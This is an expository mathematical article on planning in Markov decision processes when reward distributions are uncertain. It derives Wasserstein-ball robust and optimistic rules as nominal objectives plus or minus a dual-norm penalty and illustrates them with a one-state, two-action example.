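# Robust and Optimistic Decision Rules for Markov Decision Processes with Ambiguous Rewards

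## Planning when the reward distribution is unknown

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step an agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to another state with a probability that depends on the action. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan inventories, maintenance and medical treatment, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward, uses them too. Standard planning methods assume the average reward of every action is known. In practice someone has to estimate those averages, often from little data, and a plan that looks best on the estimates can perform badly.

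Two rules address this by replacing the single estimate with a set of reward distributions that the planner treats as possible. The planner chooses the plan that does best if the worst distribution in the set is true under the robust rule, or if the best one is true under the optimistic rule. The two rules can lead to opposite behaviour on the same data, and both are widely used.

### The planning problem

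An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), expected rewards r(s,a), a distribution p₀ for the starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is weighted by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

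An agent could also base its choices on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, when the agent knows the rewards and transitions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that uses the history.

Finding that policy by searching over π directly is awkward, because the probabilities multiply along a path and the value is in general not a concave function of π. A change of variables removes the difficulty. For a given policy, let x(s,a) be the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a:

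x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The vector x of all these numbers is the occupancy vector. The value of the policy is Σ r(s,a)·x(s,a), or r·x for short, which is linear in x.

Only some vectors x come from a policy. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere: either the agent started there, or it arrived from another state one step earlier. For every state s′ this gives a flow constraint:

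Σₐ x(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′|s,a)·x(s,a)

The starting probabilities sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities out of each pair (s,a). Summing these equations over all states s′ therefore gives X = 1 + γX, where X is the sum of all entries of x, so X = 1/(1−γ). This total is the same for every policy, and policies differ only in how they distribute it among the state-action pairs.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in a neutral state, moves to a good state (reward 1) or a bad state (reward 0), returns to the neutral state, and repeats. At γ = 0.9, it spends 5.26 of its 10 discounted steps in the neutral state and 4.74 in the other two combined. If it always takes an action that leads to the good state with probability 0.8, it spends 3.79 discounted steps there, so this policy has a value of 3.79.

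The nominal rule, which treats the estimated rewards as true, is therefore a linear program:

maximise r·x, subject to x ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

Any standard solver can solve this linear program. The planner then computes the policy from the solution x as π(a|s) = x(s,a)/Σ_b x(s,b), and can choose any action in states the agent never visits. The corners of the feasible set correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so the nominal rule never needs randomisation.

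In this program, rewards appear only in the objective and transition probabilities only in the constraints, so uncertainty about the rewards does not change the set of feasible x. Uncertainty about the transitions does, and the usual methods then need rectangularity, which roughly means that the uncertainty in one state is unrelated to the uncertainty in another.

The smallest interesting case has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. Let γ = 0.9, and let the estimated mean rewards be 1.0 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2. The single flow constraint reads x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.9(x₁ + x₂), so

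x₁ + x₂ = 10, with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

Every policy corresponds to a point (x₁, x₂) on the segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A policy that takes action 1 in 70% of steps is the point (7, 3). The estimated value is x₁ + 0.9x₂, which is 10 at one end and 9 at the other. Whether a gap of 0.1 per step justifies always taking action 1 depends on how much the planner trusts the two reward estimates, and the nominal program does not account for that trust.

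### Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, so estimation errors do not cancel out on average after a choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose that in the two-action case both actions have a true mean reward of 0.95, and each estimate is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. The pairs of estimates (1.0, 1.0), (1.0, 0.9), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.9) are then equally likely. The higher estimate is 1.0 in three of them and 0.9 in the fourth, so on average the planner expects 0.975 per step from the chosen action but gets 0.95. Over ten discounted steps, it expects 9.75 and gets 9.5. The running example's estimates, 1.0 and 0.9, are one of these pairs, so a planner who sees them cannot rule out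 that the gap is pure noise.

The general argument takes one line. Write r̂ for the estimated rewards and r for the true ones, with r̂ correct on average. Then

E[max r̂·x] ≥ max E[r̂]·x = max r·x

because on the left the choice of x can adapt to the errors in r̂, and on the right it cannot. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give this proof in terms of losses and add the other half of the problem: the policy that the planner actually adopts can at most match the true optimum, so the promise is too high on average and the delivery, if anything, too low. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, cite the same effect as their reason for abandoning the nominal rule, though they word it loosely when they call the sample average itself optimistically biased. The average for any one action, fixed in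 advance, is unbiased. Selection creates the bias.

The expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate is the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the option's true value. If all options are truly worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, it is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the errors then change which option has the highest estimate less often. For two options whose true values differ by Δ, it is 0.56·exp(−Δ²/4), which falls to 0.21 at Δ = 2. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their original article because of a programming error, but the pattern remained.

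Even an MDP with ten states and four actions in each has over a million deterministic policies. Their estimated values share the same errors, so the bias grows far more slowly than it would with a million independent estimates. Ou and Bi (2024) also point out in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period, which makes the consequences worse than in a one-off decision.

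One remedy is a Bayesian approach, in which the planner states a prior belief about how rewards vary across actions and uses it to pull extreme estimates towards the middle. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the article that coined the term used this approach, as did an overlapping article by the blogger a year later. The approach works well if the prior is sound. The robust and optimistic rules are for planners who will not commit to one prior.

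### Risk and ambiguity

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities and ambiguity when it does not. The distinction goes back at least to the work of John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight in 1921. The word "ambiguity" in this sense comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a pair of bets to illustrate the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. A bet pays $100 if it correctly predicts the colour of a ball drawn from the urn.

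Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that most people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the known urn for either colour. No probabilities can justify this, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn, black must be more likely there. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is just as inconsistent. Ellsberg acknowledged that he gathered these answers informally, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists later studies that found aversion to ambiguity in insurance, financial markets and auctions.

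In an MDP, risk is the variation of rewards around a known mean, while ambiguity is uncertainty about the reward distribution itself. More observations reduce ambiguity but not risk.

### Sets of possible distributions

Let r̃ be the random vector of rewards, with one entry per state-action pair, and let Q be a distribution for r̃. The planner starts from a reference distribution Q̂, commonly the one that puts equal weight on each observed sample, and treats every Q within distance θ of Q̂ as possible. These distributions form the ambiguity set, and θ is its radius.

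The definition needs a measure of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other:

d(Q₁,Q₂) = the smallest value of E‖r̃₁ − r̃₂‖ over all ways of pairing r̃₁ ~ Q₁ with r̃₂ ~ Q₂

The Wasserstein distance d(Q,Q̂) can be pictured as the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The Wasserstein ball is then F(θ) = {Q : d(Q,Q̂) ≤ θ}. Lowering the reward of action 1 by 0.1 in every case gives a distance of 0.1, as does lowering it by 1 in a tenth of all cases. Both changes therefore fit in a ball of radius 0.1, and both lower the mean by 0.1. The norm ‖·‖ determines how changes to several actions combine. If every entry falls by 0.1 in a problem with two actions, the distance is 0.2 when the norm adds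 up the changes and 0.1 when it counts only the largest.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the main alternative. It compares probabilities and ignores where the mass sits. For distributions on finitely many points,

KL(Q,Q̂) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/q̂ᵢ)

and it is infinite if Q gives any weight to a point where Q̂ gives none. The KL ball contains all Q with KL(Q,Q̂) ≤ θ. Say Q̂ puts probability one half on each of two rewards. Shifting the odds to 60–40 costs about 0.02 in KL terms, whether the two rewards differ by a hundredth or by ten. In Wasserstein terms the same shift costs 0.001 in the one case and 1 in the other.

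A KL ball centered on sampled data contains only reweightings of the observed rewards, so if the highest observed reward for an action is 1.2, no distribution in the ball gives that action a mean above 1.2. Likewise, none gives it a mean below the lowest observed reward. A Wasserstein ball, by contrast, can include rewards outside the observed range. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) explains that such a ball contains continuous as well as discrete distributions and, with a suitable radius, serves as a confidence set for the true one. Ruan and colleagues choose Wasserstein balls partly because divergence-based sets may admit distributions that are too extreme. However, unless the planner restricts the range of rewards, a Wasserstein ball also includes rewards that could never occur.

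A Wasserstein ball can need a very large radius to cover the true reward distribution. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of N samples and the true distribution generally shrinks only like N^(−1/m), where m is the number of uncertain quantities. With m = 20 state-action pairs, halving the distance takes about a million times as much data. The error in the estimated mean reward of a single action shrinks much faster, like 1/√N. A ball that covers the whole distribution may therefore be much more conservative than necessary for a planner who needs only the means.

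### The two rules

With an ambiguity set F(θ) in hand, the robust rule is a max-min problem and the optimistic rule a max-max problem, both over the same feasible x as before:

Robust: maximise over x the minimum over Q in F(θ) of E_Q[r̃·x]

Optimistic: maximise over x the maximum over Q in F(θ) of E_Q[r̃·x]

In the robust problem, the planner chooses a policy and then evaluates it under the worst distribution for that policy, so different policies may have different worst cases. At θ = 0 the ball contains only Q̂, and the robust and optimistic rules both reduce to the nominal one. As θ grows the two rules differ, and each can be written as a single optimization problem whose objective is the nominal value plus or minus a term in θ.

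Since r̃·x is linear in the rewards, its expectation depends on Q only through the mean reward vector. A planner who looks only at expected value therefore can't distinguish the two ways of using a budget of 0.1 described above, a small certain loss and a large rare one, but a planner who looks at quantiles, such as the reward exceeded 95% of the time, can.

Worst-case choice is older than MDPs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald made it a principle of statistical decision theory: judge each option by its worst outcome and take the option whose worst outcome is best. This is the maximin rule. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces through his discussion papers. The Hurwicz criterion scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst case:

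α · (best case) + (1 − α) · (worst case), with α between 0 and 1

Applied to policies and an ambiguity set, α = 0 gives the robust rule and α = 1 the optimistic rule.

Hurwicz also argued that only the best and worst cases can matter if preferences are transitive, respect dominance, and don't change when we relabel the possible states of the world or merge two states in which each option has the same outcome. But the 2020 post shows that these conditions contradict each other if dominance also requires a strict preference for an option that is never worse and sometimes better. The conditions also describe complete ignorance, and someone who has data is rarely completely ignorant.

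Wald and Hurwicz considered the worst outcome, whereas the rules above use the worst distribution. Ellsberg's second urn example shows the difference. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Ellsberg pointed out that neither Wald's rule nor Hurwicz's can explain these preferences, because all four bets have the same worst payoff, $0, and the same best payoff, $100.

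Judging each bet by its worst distribution does explain these choices. A bet on red has an expected value of $33 whatever the mixture, while a bet on black may be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" has an expected value of $67 whatever the mixture, while "red or yellow" may be worth only $33. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this reasoning as maxmin expected utility, giving axioms under which a decision maker ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. The robust rule ranks policies the same way.

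Whether people should choose this way is a separate question. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu told Ellsberg that they would not. Leonard Savage did when Ellsberg tested him, although such choices violate his axioms. The theory leaves the size of the set to the decision maker, so it gives no guidance on choosing θ in an MDP.

### Exploration and exploitation

So far, the planner decides once, using the information it already has. An agent that keeps acting also learns as it acts, and it has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (taking another action to learn about its reward).

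An example from Grand-Clément shows how much an agent can gain from a single trial. There is again one state with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. At γ = 0.9, the fixed policy with the best worst case picks each action half the time and earns an expected total of 5. An agent that sees its rewards can pick at random once, learn which action gives 1, and keep choosing it, for an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

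That advantage disappears in the worst case when the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set then includes the case in which both actions give a reward of 0.5, where there is nothing to learn and every policy earns 5. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the set of rewards is convex and compact, observing rewards does not improve the best worst-case guarantee. Wasserstein balls produce convex sets of mean rewards, so the robust rule gives an agent no reason to explore.

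The optimistic rule leads the agent to try actions it has rarely observed, because even an action with a poor estimate may have a high best case. Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that best-case optimisation over an ambiguity set yields the upper-confidence-bound algorithms common in reinforcement learning, which add a bonus to each action's estimate according to how uncertain it is. An agent that overrates an action soon collects data that correct the mistake, whereas an agent that underrates an action may never take it again and so never correct the error. This reasoning assumes that the agent can keep acting and observing. A planner who must choose a policy from a fixed set of records cannot correct the estimate of an overrated action, and loses the full shortfall at every step.

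## Derivation: planning for the worst reward distribution

To score a policy, the robust rule needs the lowest expected return that the policy could have under any distribution in the ambiguity set. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but for a Wasserstein ball the search reduces to a formula. Ruan and colleagues prove that for a policy with occupancy vector x,

min over Q in F(θ) of E_Q[r̃·x] = r̂·x − θ‖x‖∗

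Here r̂ is the mean reward vector under the reference distribution Q̂, and ‖x‖∗ is the dual norm of x. The planner therefore solves

maximise r̂·x − θ‖x‖∗, subject to x ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

This is the nominal program with one extra term. The optimistic rule adds the same term instead of subtracting it. Every norm is convex, so the robust objective is concave and any local maximum is global.

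The definition of the dual norm is

‖x‖∗ = the maximum of δ·x over all vectors δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

It gives the most by which the return can change when the reward vector moves by one unit in the transport norm. Scaling δ gives the inequality that the proof needs: for every δ,

δ·x ≥ −‖δ‖·‖x‖∗

and for every length there is some δ that makes the two sides equal.

### The duality argument

A distribution is in the ball if Q̂ can be turned into it by moving probability mass an average distance of at most θ. The proof replaces this limit with a penalty of λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance moved.

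Take any Q in the ball, and pair its reward vectors ξ with the reference vectors r so that E‖ξ − r‖ ≤ θ. For every λ ≥ 0,

E[ξ·x] ≥ E[ξ·x] + λ(E‖ξ − r‖ − θ) ≥ E_Q̂[min over ξ of (ξ·x + λ‖ξ − r‖)] − λθ

The first inequality holds because the term in round brackets is at most zero. The second holds because choosing the best ξ separately for each r can only lower the average. The right-hand side no longer depends on Q, so every λ gives a lower bound on the worst case.

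To find the inner minimum, write ξ = r + δ and apply the inequality for the dual norm:

r·x + δ·x + λ‖δ‖ ≥ r·x + (λ − ‖x‖∗)‖δ‖

If λ ≥ ‖x‖∗, the penalty for moving mass is at least as large as the resulting drop in return, so the minimum is r·x, attained at δ = 0. If λ < ‖x‖∗, moving in some direction lowers the return by more than the penalty. Moving further in that direction lowers the objective without limit, so the minimum is −∞ and the bound is useless.

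The remaining bound, r̂·x − λθ for λ ≥ ‖x‖∗, is highest at λ = ‖x‖∗, where it equals r̂·x − θ‖x‖∗. To show that the worst case reaches this bound, Ruan and colleagues cite a general duality theorem that Gao and Kleywegt proved in 2016.

### Only the mean rewards matter

A shorter derivation does not need the theorem. The return r̃·x is linear in the rewards, so E_Q[r̃·x] = m·x, where m is the mean reward vector under Q. This also holds outside robust planning. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that random rewards can be replaced with their means when the objective is based on expected return.

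As Q ranges over the Wasserstein ball, m ranges over exactly the vectors with ‖m − r̂‖ ≤ θ. No mean can lie further away, because the distance between two averages is at most the average distance between the paired vectors:

‖m − r̂‖ ≤ E‖ξ − r‖ ≤ θ

Conversely, the planner can reach any vector r̂ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ θ by adding δ to every reward vector in the reference distribution, which moves all the mass by ‖δ‖. So the worst case over distributions is the worst case over a ball of mean vectors, and by the definition of the dual norm

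min over ‖δ‖ ≤ θ of (r̂ + δ)·x = r̂·x − θ‖x‖∗

The formula depends on the reference distribution only through its mean, r̂. It is a valid lower bound on a policy's true value as long as the true mean vector is within θ of r̂, even if the true distribution lies far outside the Wasserstein ball. With n independent samples of each of k state-action pairs, and rewards with standard deviation σ, the L2 error of the mean vector is typically about σ√(k/n). For two actions and σ = 0.5, that is 0.2 after about a dozen samples of each and 0.1 after 50.

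Both proofs assume that rewards can take any value. If the planner knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding δ to all of them may push some outside this range. The formula still gives a lower bound, but it may be too pessimistic. For example, it can give a worst-case mean of −0.1 for an action with an estimated mean of 0.1 and a radius of 0.2, which is impossible.

### Three transport norms

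The norm that measures transport determines how the budget θ can be spread over the state-action pairs in the worst case. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman et al., 2023) derives the worst rewards for a given policy for each norm.

Under the L2 norm, the dual norm is also L2, and the worst case lowers the reward for each state-action pair by θ·x(s,a)/‖x‖₂, in proportion to how often the policy collects it. The planner maximises r̂·x − θt subject to ‖x‖₂ ≤ t and the flow constraints. The points (x, t) with ‖x‖₂ ≤ t form a cone, so this is a second-order cone program, which standard commercial solvers handle efficiently.

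For the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the dual norm of x is its largest entry. The worst case applies the whole budget to the pair that the policy visits most, or divides it among pairs that tie. The planner solves a linear program that maximises r̂·x − θt subject to x(s,a) ≤ t for every pair.

Under the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value, the dual norm of x is the sum of its entries. That sum is 1/(1−γ) for every policy, so the penalty is the constant θ/(1−γ). The worst case lowers every reward by θ, so the forecast return is lower, but the robust policy is the same as the nominal one at any radius.

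All three norms treat every pair alike, so an estimate from two observations is trusted as much as one from a thousand. The L1 and L2 penalties also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose an action that a policy always takes appears twice in the model under different names. The policy can then split its ten discounted steps evenly between the two copies. Its L2 penalty falls from 10θ to 7.07θ, although the problem is the same, because the ball treats the copies as separate sources of error.

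A weighted norm can fix both problems. Ruan and colleagues measure transport in their quantile model by √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), where Σ is a covariance matrix. The dual norm is then √(xᵀΣx), so a pair with a large variance adds more to the penalty. If two copies of one action are strongly correlated, almost all of the gain from splitting disappears.

### The running example

In the example with one state and two actions, r̂ = (1.0, 0.9) and x₁ + x₂ = 10. Let a be the share of steps in which the policy takes action 1. With the L2 norm, the worst-case value is

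10 · (0.9 + 0.1a − θ√(a² + (1−a)²))

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1 = θ(2a − 1)/√(a² + (1−a)²). At a = 1 the right-hand side equals θ, so for θ ≤ 0.1 raising a always helps and the policy stays on action 1. Beyond that the solution is

a = ½ + 0.05/√(2θ² − 0.01)

At θ = 0.2 this gives a = 0.689, so the policy takes action 1 in about 69% of steps and action 2 in the rest. Its worst-case value is 8.18, compared with 10 − 0.2·10 = 8.0 for action 1 alone and 7.0 for action 2 alone. As θ grows, a falls towards one half, reaching 0.62 at θ = 0.3 and 0.54 at θ = 1.

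With the L1 norm, the penalty is θ times the larger of x₁ and x₂, so the policy stays on action 1 below θ = 0.1 and jumps to an even split above it.

| Transport norm | Penalty | Program | Share of action 1 at θ = 0.2 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | θ × largest occupancy | linear | 50% | 8.50 |
| L2 | θ × root of summed squares | second-order cone | 69% | 8.18 |
| L∞ | θ/(1−γ) | nominal | 100% | 8.00 |

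The worst-case values differ because the balls differ in size. At the same radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball. A radius of 0.2 therefore allows a different amount of ambiguity under each norm, so a planner who changes the norm has to choose θ again.

The 69–31 policy has a nominal value of 9.69, so it gives up 0.31 under the estimated rewards to gain 0.18 in the worst case. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, studied this tradeoff for the case where each state's rewards lie in a polytope (a region with flat faces). They maximise w·(nominal value) + (1 − w)·(worst-case value), and a variant of the simplex method finds the best policies for every w between 0 and 1 in one run. In their machine-maintenance example, the nominal policy has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, compared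 with 18.76 and 25.68 for the fully robust policy.

For a Wasserstein ball, the same weighted objective is r̂·x − (1 − w)θ‖x‖∗, so giving weight w to the nominal value in effect multiplies the radius by 1 − w. With w = ½ and θ = 0.2, the effective radius is 0.1, and the policy goes back to action 1.

### Why the robust rule randomises

The nominal rule never needs to randomise, because its objective is linear. The robust rule may need to, because its objective is curved and its maximum can lie between the corners of the feasible set.

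At θ = 0.2, the worst case for always choosing action 1 lowers that action's mean reward from 1.0 to 0.8 and leaves action 2 at 0.9. The worst case for the 69–31 policy lowers action 1 by 0.182 and action 2 by 0.082, so both means become 0.818 and every policy earns 8.18 under these rewards. The threshold is θ = 0.1 because, below it, the worst case can't bring action 1 down to the level of action 2.

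Gadot and colleagues prove that the order of the two choices does not matter when the set of rewards is convex. The best worst-case value is the same if the worst reward vector is chosen first and the planner responds to it. In the example, this vector is the mean vector in the ball whose higher entry is as low as possible, which is again (0.818, 0.818).

For any fixed reward vector m, one of the two pure actions does at least as well as any mixture. Randomising helps only because the planner must commit to a policy without knowing m. If the estimates are right, the mixture earns 0.31 less than action 1 alone. If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 2 is worth 0.9, the mixture earns 8.31, while action 1 alone earns 8.0.

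Randomising can also be impossible. Ruan and colleagues point out that some medical settings rule it out for practical and philosophical reasons, and that randomised policies are harder to evaluate and reproduce after deployment. In a problem with a single state, every deterministic policy has the same L2 penalty of θ/(1−γ), so a planner who cannot randomise chooses the policy that is best under the nominal rewards.

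### Robustness as regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation means adding a penalty to an objective, usually to stop a solution from fitting the data too closely. The robust rule also adds a penalty, θ‖x‖∗. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already penalise policies for other reasons, and each of these penalties may likewise amount to protection against some set of rewards.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves such an equivalence when the rewards in each state s can differ from their estimates by any vector in a set R_s, regardless of the errors in other states. The robust value of a policy is then its ordinary value with a deduction from the reward at each visit to s, equal to the largest expected loss that R_s allows given the policy's action probabilities there. If R_s is an L2 ball of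 radius α, the deduction is α‖π_s‖₂, where π_s is the vector of those probabilities. It is α for a deterministic choice and α/√k for an even split among k actions. With one state and α = 10θ, this is the penalty in the running example, θ‖x‖₂ = 10·θ‖π‖₂.

The most common penalty in practice uses entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest for an even split. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic add a multiple τ of the entropy to the reward at every step, mainly to keep the agent exploring. Derman and colleagues derive the reward set behind this bonus for τ = 1, in which the reward of action a may change by ln(1/π(a|s)) or more. This is an odd kind of robustness because the set depends on the policy and doesn't protect against overestimated rewards, since ln(1/π) is never negative and so no change in the set lowers a reward.

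Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, obtain a more sensible set by using a divergence in place of the entropy. Subtracting τ times the KL divergence between the policy and an even split gives the same objective as adding τ times the entropy, apart from the constant τ ln k. The best policy is therefore the same, but the reward set behind it is different. For one state and a vector u of reductions,

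π·r̂ − τ·KL(π, even split) = min of π·(r̂ − u) over all u for which the average of exp(u_a/τ) over the k actions is at most 1

This set does not depend on the policy, and it contains the original estimates (u = 0). No single reward in it falls by more than τ ln k. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, earlier plots based on plain entropy had suggested that such policies were not robust even to the reward they were trained on, and that stronger regularisation could make them less robust. They find the opposite in both cases. They also show that the policy is guaranteed to earn at least its regularised value under every reward in the set.

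In the running example, the entropy bonus produces the same 69–31 policy at τ = 0.126. The worst case lowers the reward of action 1 by 0.04 and raises that of action 2 by 0.06, so both become 0.96 and the guaranteed value is 9.60, compared with 8.18 for the L2 ball. Two penalties can therefore give the same policy but protect against very different errors. They also differ when the penalty is small. With the L2 ball, the policy takes only action 1 until θ reaches 0.1, whereas with the entropy bonus it mixes at any τ above zero, taking action 2 in 0.7% of steps at τ = 0.02.

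*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives the most general version. It replaces the linear objective r·x with any concave function of the occupancies, under mild conditions, and shows that the resulting policy is optimal for some worst-case reward. This covers entropy, and also imitation learning, which aims to match an expert's occupancies. The result is limited because a worst-case reward can have many optimal policies. In the running example the worst-case reward is (0.818, 0.818), for which every policy is optimal. A planner who knew only this reward could not recover the 69–31 split, because the split comes from the penalty.

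### When all states share one budget

The Wasserstein ball of Ruan and colleagues covers the whole reward vector, so all states draw on one budget θ. Gadot and colleagues start from a set of reward vectors within distance α of an estimate, with no distributions involved, and get the same formula with α in place of θ, as the reduction to mean rewards predicts. They call the penalty frequency regularisation, because it depends on how often the policy visits each pair. They also compare it with narrower ways of sharing the budget:

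- If each state-action pair has its own interval of half-width α(s,a), the total deduction is Σ x(s,a)·α(s,a). This is linear in x, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the running example, half-widths of 0.2 for action 1 and 0.05 for action 2 give worst-case rewards of 0.8 and 0.85, and the robust rule switches completely to action 2.
- If each state has its own ball of radius α_s, the deduction is Σ x(s)·α_s·‖π_s‖, where x(s) is the total occupancy of the state. The policy may randomise over actions within a state, but it gains nothing from spreading its time over more states.
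- If one ball covers everything, the deduction is α‖x‖∗, and the policy may gain from spreading over states as well as actions.

An agent can stay in one state for a reward of 1.0 per step, or alternate between that state and another for 0.95 per step. At γ = 0.9, the nominal values are 10 and 9.5. With a separate L2 ball of radius 0.2 in each state, both policies lose 2.0 in the worst case, so staying is better, with a value of 8.0 against 7.5. With one ball of the same radius shared across the states, staying still loses 2.0, but alternating splits its discounted occupancy into 5.26 and 4.74 and so loses only 1.42. Alternating is then better, with a value of 8.08 against 8.0.

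The right answer depends on where the errors come from. Separate balls let every state be at its worst at once, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent. A shared ball rules that out, but at a radius of 0.2 it also rules out an error of 0.2 in both states at once, which a single fault in the reward model could easily cause. Gadot and colleagues tested both on rewards with correlated Gaussian noise. Over the worst 5% of draws, the shared ball gave better returns and was less sensitive to the choice of radius.

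In large problems the occupancy vector is too long for a conic solver, so the planner has to improve a policy step by step. Gadot and colleagues change the policy a little at a time in the direction that improves its return under the current worst-case rewards. For Lp norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞, they prove that the gap to the best worst-case value shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Small changes are needed because switching fully to the best policy for the current worst-case rewards at each step can cycle forever. In the running example at θ = 0.2, the worst-case rewards against action 1 are (0.8, 0.9), so the planner would switch to action 2. Against action 2 they are (1.0, 0.7), so it would switch back and never reach the mixture.

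### Recent extensions

Potential-based reward shaping changes the rewards without changing the ranking of policies. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each move from s to s′. Along any path the discounted added terms cancel except at the start, so the value of every policy changes by the same amount, the negative of the average of Φ over starting states. The worst case under the L∞ norm lowers every reward by θ, which is the same as shaping with Φ = θ/(1−γ) in every state. This is another way to see why using that norm never changes the policy.

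Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the usual reward sets contain many such equivalent rewards. An algorithm searching for the worst reward from noisy samples can waste steps moving between them. Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each group of equivalent rewards and prove that the robust value of every policy stays the same. For sets based on entropy or KL divergence, it is enough to replace the estimated reward with its representative before solving the usual regularised problem.

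The proof assumes that shaping leaves the starting value unchanged, and the solution can change without this condition. In the running example, adding the same amount to both rewards preserves the ranking of policies but shifts their values. If a planner ignores the condition and keeps only the difference between the two rewards, the solution depends on how the planner represents that difference. With the L2 ball at θ = 0.2, the solution moves from 69–31 to an even split if the two rewards are set to sum to zero, and to action 2 alone if the reward of action 2 is fixed at zero.

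*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies Wasserstein balls to transition probabilities. It uses the same kind of duality, with a multiplier λ that penalizes moving probability mass. For rewards, the optimal λ is always ‖x‖∗. For transitions, the harm from moving mass depends on the values of the states it moves to, which depend on the policy and on the worst case at later steps. The optimal λ then usually has no closed formula, so the method must find it at every step, working backwards from the final one.

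## Derivation: planning for the best reward distribution

The optimistic rule scores a policy by the highest expected return that it could have under any distribution in the ambiguity set. The highest value of E_Q[r̃·x] is minus the lowest value of E_Q[−r̃·x], and the duality argument for the robust rule gives that lowest value. Since a vector and its negative have the same norm, Ruan and colleagues obtain

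max over Q in F(θ) of E_Q[r̃·x] = r̂·x + θ‖x‖∗

so the planner solves

maximise r̂·x + θ‖x‖∗, subject to x ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

Gadot and colleagues derived the worst-case rewards, and reversing the sign of each reward change gives the best-case rewards. Under the L2 norm, for example, the best case raises the reward of each state-action pair by θ·x(s,a)/‖x‖₂.

With both formulas in hand, the Hurwicz criterion becomes simple. Weighting the best case by α and the worst case by 1 − α gives

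r̂·x + (2α − 1)θ‖x‖∗

At α = ½ this is the nominal rule. Below ½ it is the robust rule with radius (1 − 2α)θ, and above ½ it is the optimistic rule with radius (2α − 1)θ. In the running example with an L2 ball and θ = 0.2, the planner returns to action 1 whenever α ≥ ¼.

Jiang and Xie also use the two rules together in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (2024). They note that the gap between the two optimal values limits how much a planner can lose by not knowing the true distribution. In the running example, the optimistic value is 12 and the robust value is 8.18, so under any reward vector in the ball, the robust policy earns at most 3.82 less than the best policy for that vector. This limit can be loose. Here, the largest shortfall of the 69–31 policy is 1.26.

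### Why the optimistic problem is harder

The robust objective is concave, so a planner who keeps improving a policy in small steps eventually reaches the best one. The optimistic objective is convex, so a policy can be better than all nearby policies without being the best overall.

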